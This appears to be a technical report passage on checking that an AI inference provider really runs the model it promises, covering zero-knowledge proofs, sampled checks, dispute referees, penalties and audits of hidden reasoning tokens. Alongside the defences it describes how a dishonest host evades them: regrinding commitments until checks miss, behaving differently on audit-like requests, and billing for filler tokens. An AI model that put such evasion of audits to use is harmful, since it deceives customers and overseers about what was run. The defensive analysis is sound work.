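*Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, a paper submitted to a 2024 conference, presented the first such proof for a classifier of full-sized photographs. Language models are much larger than that classifier. The table gives proving times for zkGPT and zkLLM from *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026), for ZKTorch from *DiFR*, and for SLP from Lim and Yong, who developed it. The times were measured on different machines, so they are only roughly comparable.

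| System | Model | Time to prove | Share of the calculation proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | about 25 seconds | all |
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | under 15 minutes | all |
| ZKTorch | Llama 2, 7 billion | 44 minutes per token | all |
| SLP | TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | 21 minutes | all |
| SLP | Llama 2, 70 billion | 21 minutes | 5 of 163 parts |

*DiFR* estimates that zkLLM would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer if it proved each token separately. This estimate is probably too high, because one proof can cover a whole text. When Lim and Yong doubled TinyLlama's text from 8 to 16 tokens, the proving time rose only from 94.8 to 99.0 seconds, since most of the work depends on the weights. They also put 12 short requests into one proof, which took 182 seconds instead of the 1,188 they estimated for separate proofs.

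This method is still too slow for serving customers. In the 70-billion-weight run, producing the calculation to be proved took 13.5 hours for a text of at most eight tokens. Verification took 46 seconds and did not need the weights.

Proof systems also use whole numbers where the original model uses fractions, so a customer who requires a proof gets a slightly different model. The most likely token was the same in SLP's version of TinyLlama as in the original about 85% of the time.

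### Proving only part of the work

SLP handles a model with 70 billion weights by having the host prove only a sample of the calculation. The host divides the calculation into 163 parts and commits to the numbers that pass from each part to the next. A random draw then selects three parts, and the host proves those as well as the first and last. Lim and Yong do not claim that this version hides the weights. They work for TrueOpen, which plans to use the protocol commercially.

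A host that ran a model needing less compute throughout would get nearly every part wrong and almost certainly fail. If only one of the 161 middle parts is false, the chance of selecting it is 3/161, or 1.9%. That host still has to run the genuine model for almost everything else, so it saves little compute, but someone who wants to falsify one particular answer may not mind.

The draw that selects which parts are checked must come after the commitment, and the host must not control the draw. In the version that Lim and Yong timed, the host computes the draw from its own commitment. It can therefore make a false commitment, see which parts are selected, and try again until the draw misses the false ones. With GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. To prevent such retries, the host should register one commitment per request before the validator supplies a random number.

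*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) samples whole requests instead. The host serves its ordinary model, without converting it to whole numbers, and commits to the scores behind each token. The validator selects a few requests, and for each one the host proves how far its scores are from those a full-precision copy would give for the same text. Over many requests, honest rounding produces a stable spread of small distances, while a substitute model shifts or widens that spread. The validator never sees the weights, and Guo and colleagues report that the scheme reduces the host's throughput by less than 1%.

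### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

Proofs take a lot of computation because they must let a validator check the calculation without repeating it. If a second party can repeat it, a referee can settle a disagreement with very little work. Suppose the host's calculation has eight steps, and a challenger with the same weights gets a different answer. The host and the challenger each commit to the state of their calculation after every step.

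1. The referee asks for both hashes after step 4. They match, so the disagreement arose later.
2. It asks for the hashes after step 6. They differ, so the disagreement arose in step 5 or 6.
3. It asks for the hashes after step 5. They match, so the parties agree on what went into step 6 but not on what came out.
4. The referee recomputes step 6 and rules against whoever got it wrong.

Each question halves the range of steps in dispute, so resolving a dispute over a million-step calculation takes about 20 questions. The referee needs only the inputs and weights for the disputed step, which it can check against the earlier commitments. It does not have to trust either party, and an honest party always wins. The developer is a natural challenger because it already has the weights, and the validator could be the referee.

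The procedure relies on honest parties getting identical numbers. If they use different chips, rounding may make their hashes differ at the first step, and the referee will judge a harmless difference. The contract could specify the exact software and hardware, or the referee could allow a tolerance at each step. Lim and Yong cite TAO, a 2026 system with such tolerances. They also cite a result by Or Zamir showing that small deviations in each layer, all within tolerance, can steer a network's final output. A dishonest host might exploit this, so tolerances make the verdict less certain.

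Someone also has to raise the dispute. If nobody with the weights ever repeats the host's work, it can cheat without being challenged.

### Making cheating unprofitable

Checking every answer would cost too much with most of these methods, but a validator can deter cheating by checking a few. Let $s$ be the host's saving from cheating on one request, $c$ the share of requests checked, $d$ the chance that a check detects cheating, and $F$ the penalty for each detected request. Cheating does not pay if

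$$c\,d\,F>s$$

Suppose a cheaper model saves the host \$0.002 per request, the validator checks 1% of requests, and each check detects cheating 95% of the time. The penalty then has to exceed

$$\frac{0.002}{0.01\times 0.95}\approx \$0.21$$

A host that cheated on a million requests would save \$2,000. The validator would check about 10,000 of them and detect cheating in about 9,500, so a penalty of 21 cents per detection would cancel the saving.

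A less reliable check needs a larger penalty. If a host falsifies one middle part of SLP's 70-billion-weight calculation, the check has a 1.9% chance of selecting that part, so the required penalty rises to about \$10.73.

Large penalties hurt honest hosts if the check sometimes fails them by mistake. With a false positive rate of 1% and a penalty of 21 cents, an honest host loses an average of \$0.00002 per request. If the contract set the penalty at \$21 to be safe, the honest host would lose \$0.0021 per request, which is more than a dishonest host saves by cheating. The host also has to be able to pay the penalty, which is why OML asks for collateral.

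The number of checks also matters, because a customer may want to detect cheating as well as deter it. As with OML's secret tests, a few dozen reliable checks are usually enough to catch a host that cheats on 10% of requests. Guo and colleagues consider a much weaker check, which detects only 1% of cheated requests but never flags an honest host. A customer would need about 3,000 of these checks for a 95% chance of catching the same host. That is still very few for a service that answers billions of requests a day.

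All of this assumes that the host can't predict which requests the validator will check. If it can, it will cheat only on the others and avoid any penalty. Guo and colleagues assume that the validator's requests look like everyone else's. A host might still spot them, and Cai and colleagues describe a host that substitutes another model less often when a pattern of requests resembles an audit.

The validator can more safely choose which requests to check after the host has answered them. The host sends every answer with a fingerprint or commitment, and the validator then picks from the completed requests using a random number that neither side could have predicted. By then the host can't go back and use the genuine model for those requests. Customers must be willing to release their prompts, and the host must keep the records needed for a check. A host that misses the deadline for producing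 these records should fail, since it could otherwise withhold them whenever they would expose it.

### The right weights and the right customer

A proof shows that the committed weights produced an answer, but the host could have committed to the wrong weights. Gong and colleagues show that a dishonest company can commit to weights that make a large declared model do only the work of a small one, and every proof is still valid. The developer can prevent this by registering the commitment, so that customers don't take it from the host. This does not help when the developer is also the host.

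Quantised copies complicate registration, because the developer may have signed only the original. A validator could quantise the original and compare the result with the host's copy, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) reports that the two do not always match exactly, even without tampering. For one common 4-bit format, it found that the smallest detectable alteration was between 0.02% and 0.2% of the weights, depending on how many kinds of machine the validator had to allow for. In a model with 70 billion weights, that is 14 million to 140 million. The developer can avoid the problem by quantising the model and registering that copy. When the result is reproducible, independent parties can rebuild the copy and publish, in a log that nobody can edit, whether it matched.

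A host could also supply evidence to some customers and run a cheaper service for the rest. The contract should require evidence with every answer, and customers' software should reject answers without it. The evidence also has to match the answer the customer received. When Lim and Yong changed one token of an answer after making the proof, verification failed. It would therefore also fail if a reseller rewrote the answer.

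### Counting hidden tokens

A host could use 6,000 hidden reasoning tokens and bill for 9,000, and nothing in the visible answer would show it. The validator can check the bill if the host has to commit to the hidden tokens when it answers. For selected requests, the host then reveals those tokens to the validator, which counts them.

The host could add 3,000 tokens of filler to reach the number it billed for. TOPLOC would not detect the filler, because the host can compute genuine activations for any text. Token-DiFR probably would detect it, because the promised model would not have chosen those tokens with that seed. Guo and colleagues similarly treat overbilling as extra steps that the promised model would not have taken, so their check on the model also detects overbilling.

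To rerun the hidden text, the validator has to see it, and developers hide reasoning partly to keep it from people who would train other models on it. CoIn, a 2025 proposal for auditing hidden tokens, reveals less. The host puts a fingerprint of each hidden token into a Merkle tree, and the auditor checks the token count against the tree and examines a few parts of the text for relevance to the answer. A host can't bill for tokens missing from the tree, but filler on the right subject might pass the relevance check. To rule out filler, the validator has to rerun the hidden text with its seed, or the host has to prove that the promised model wrote it.
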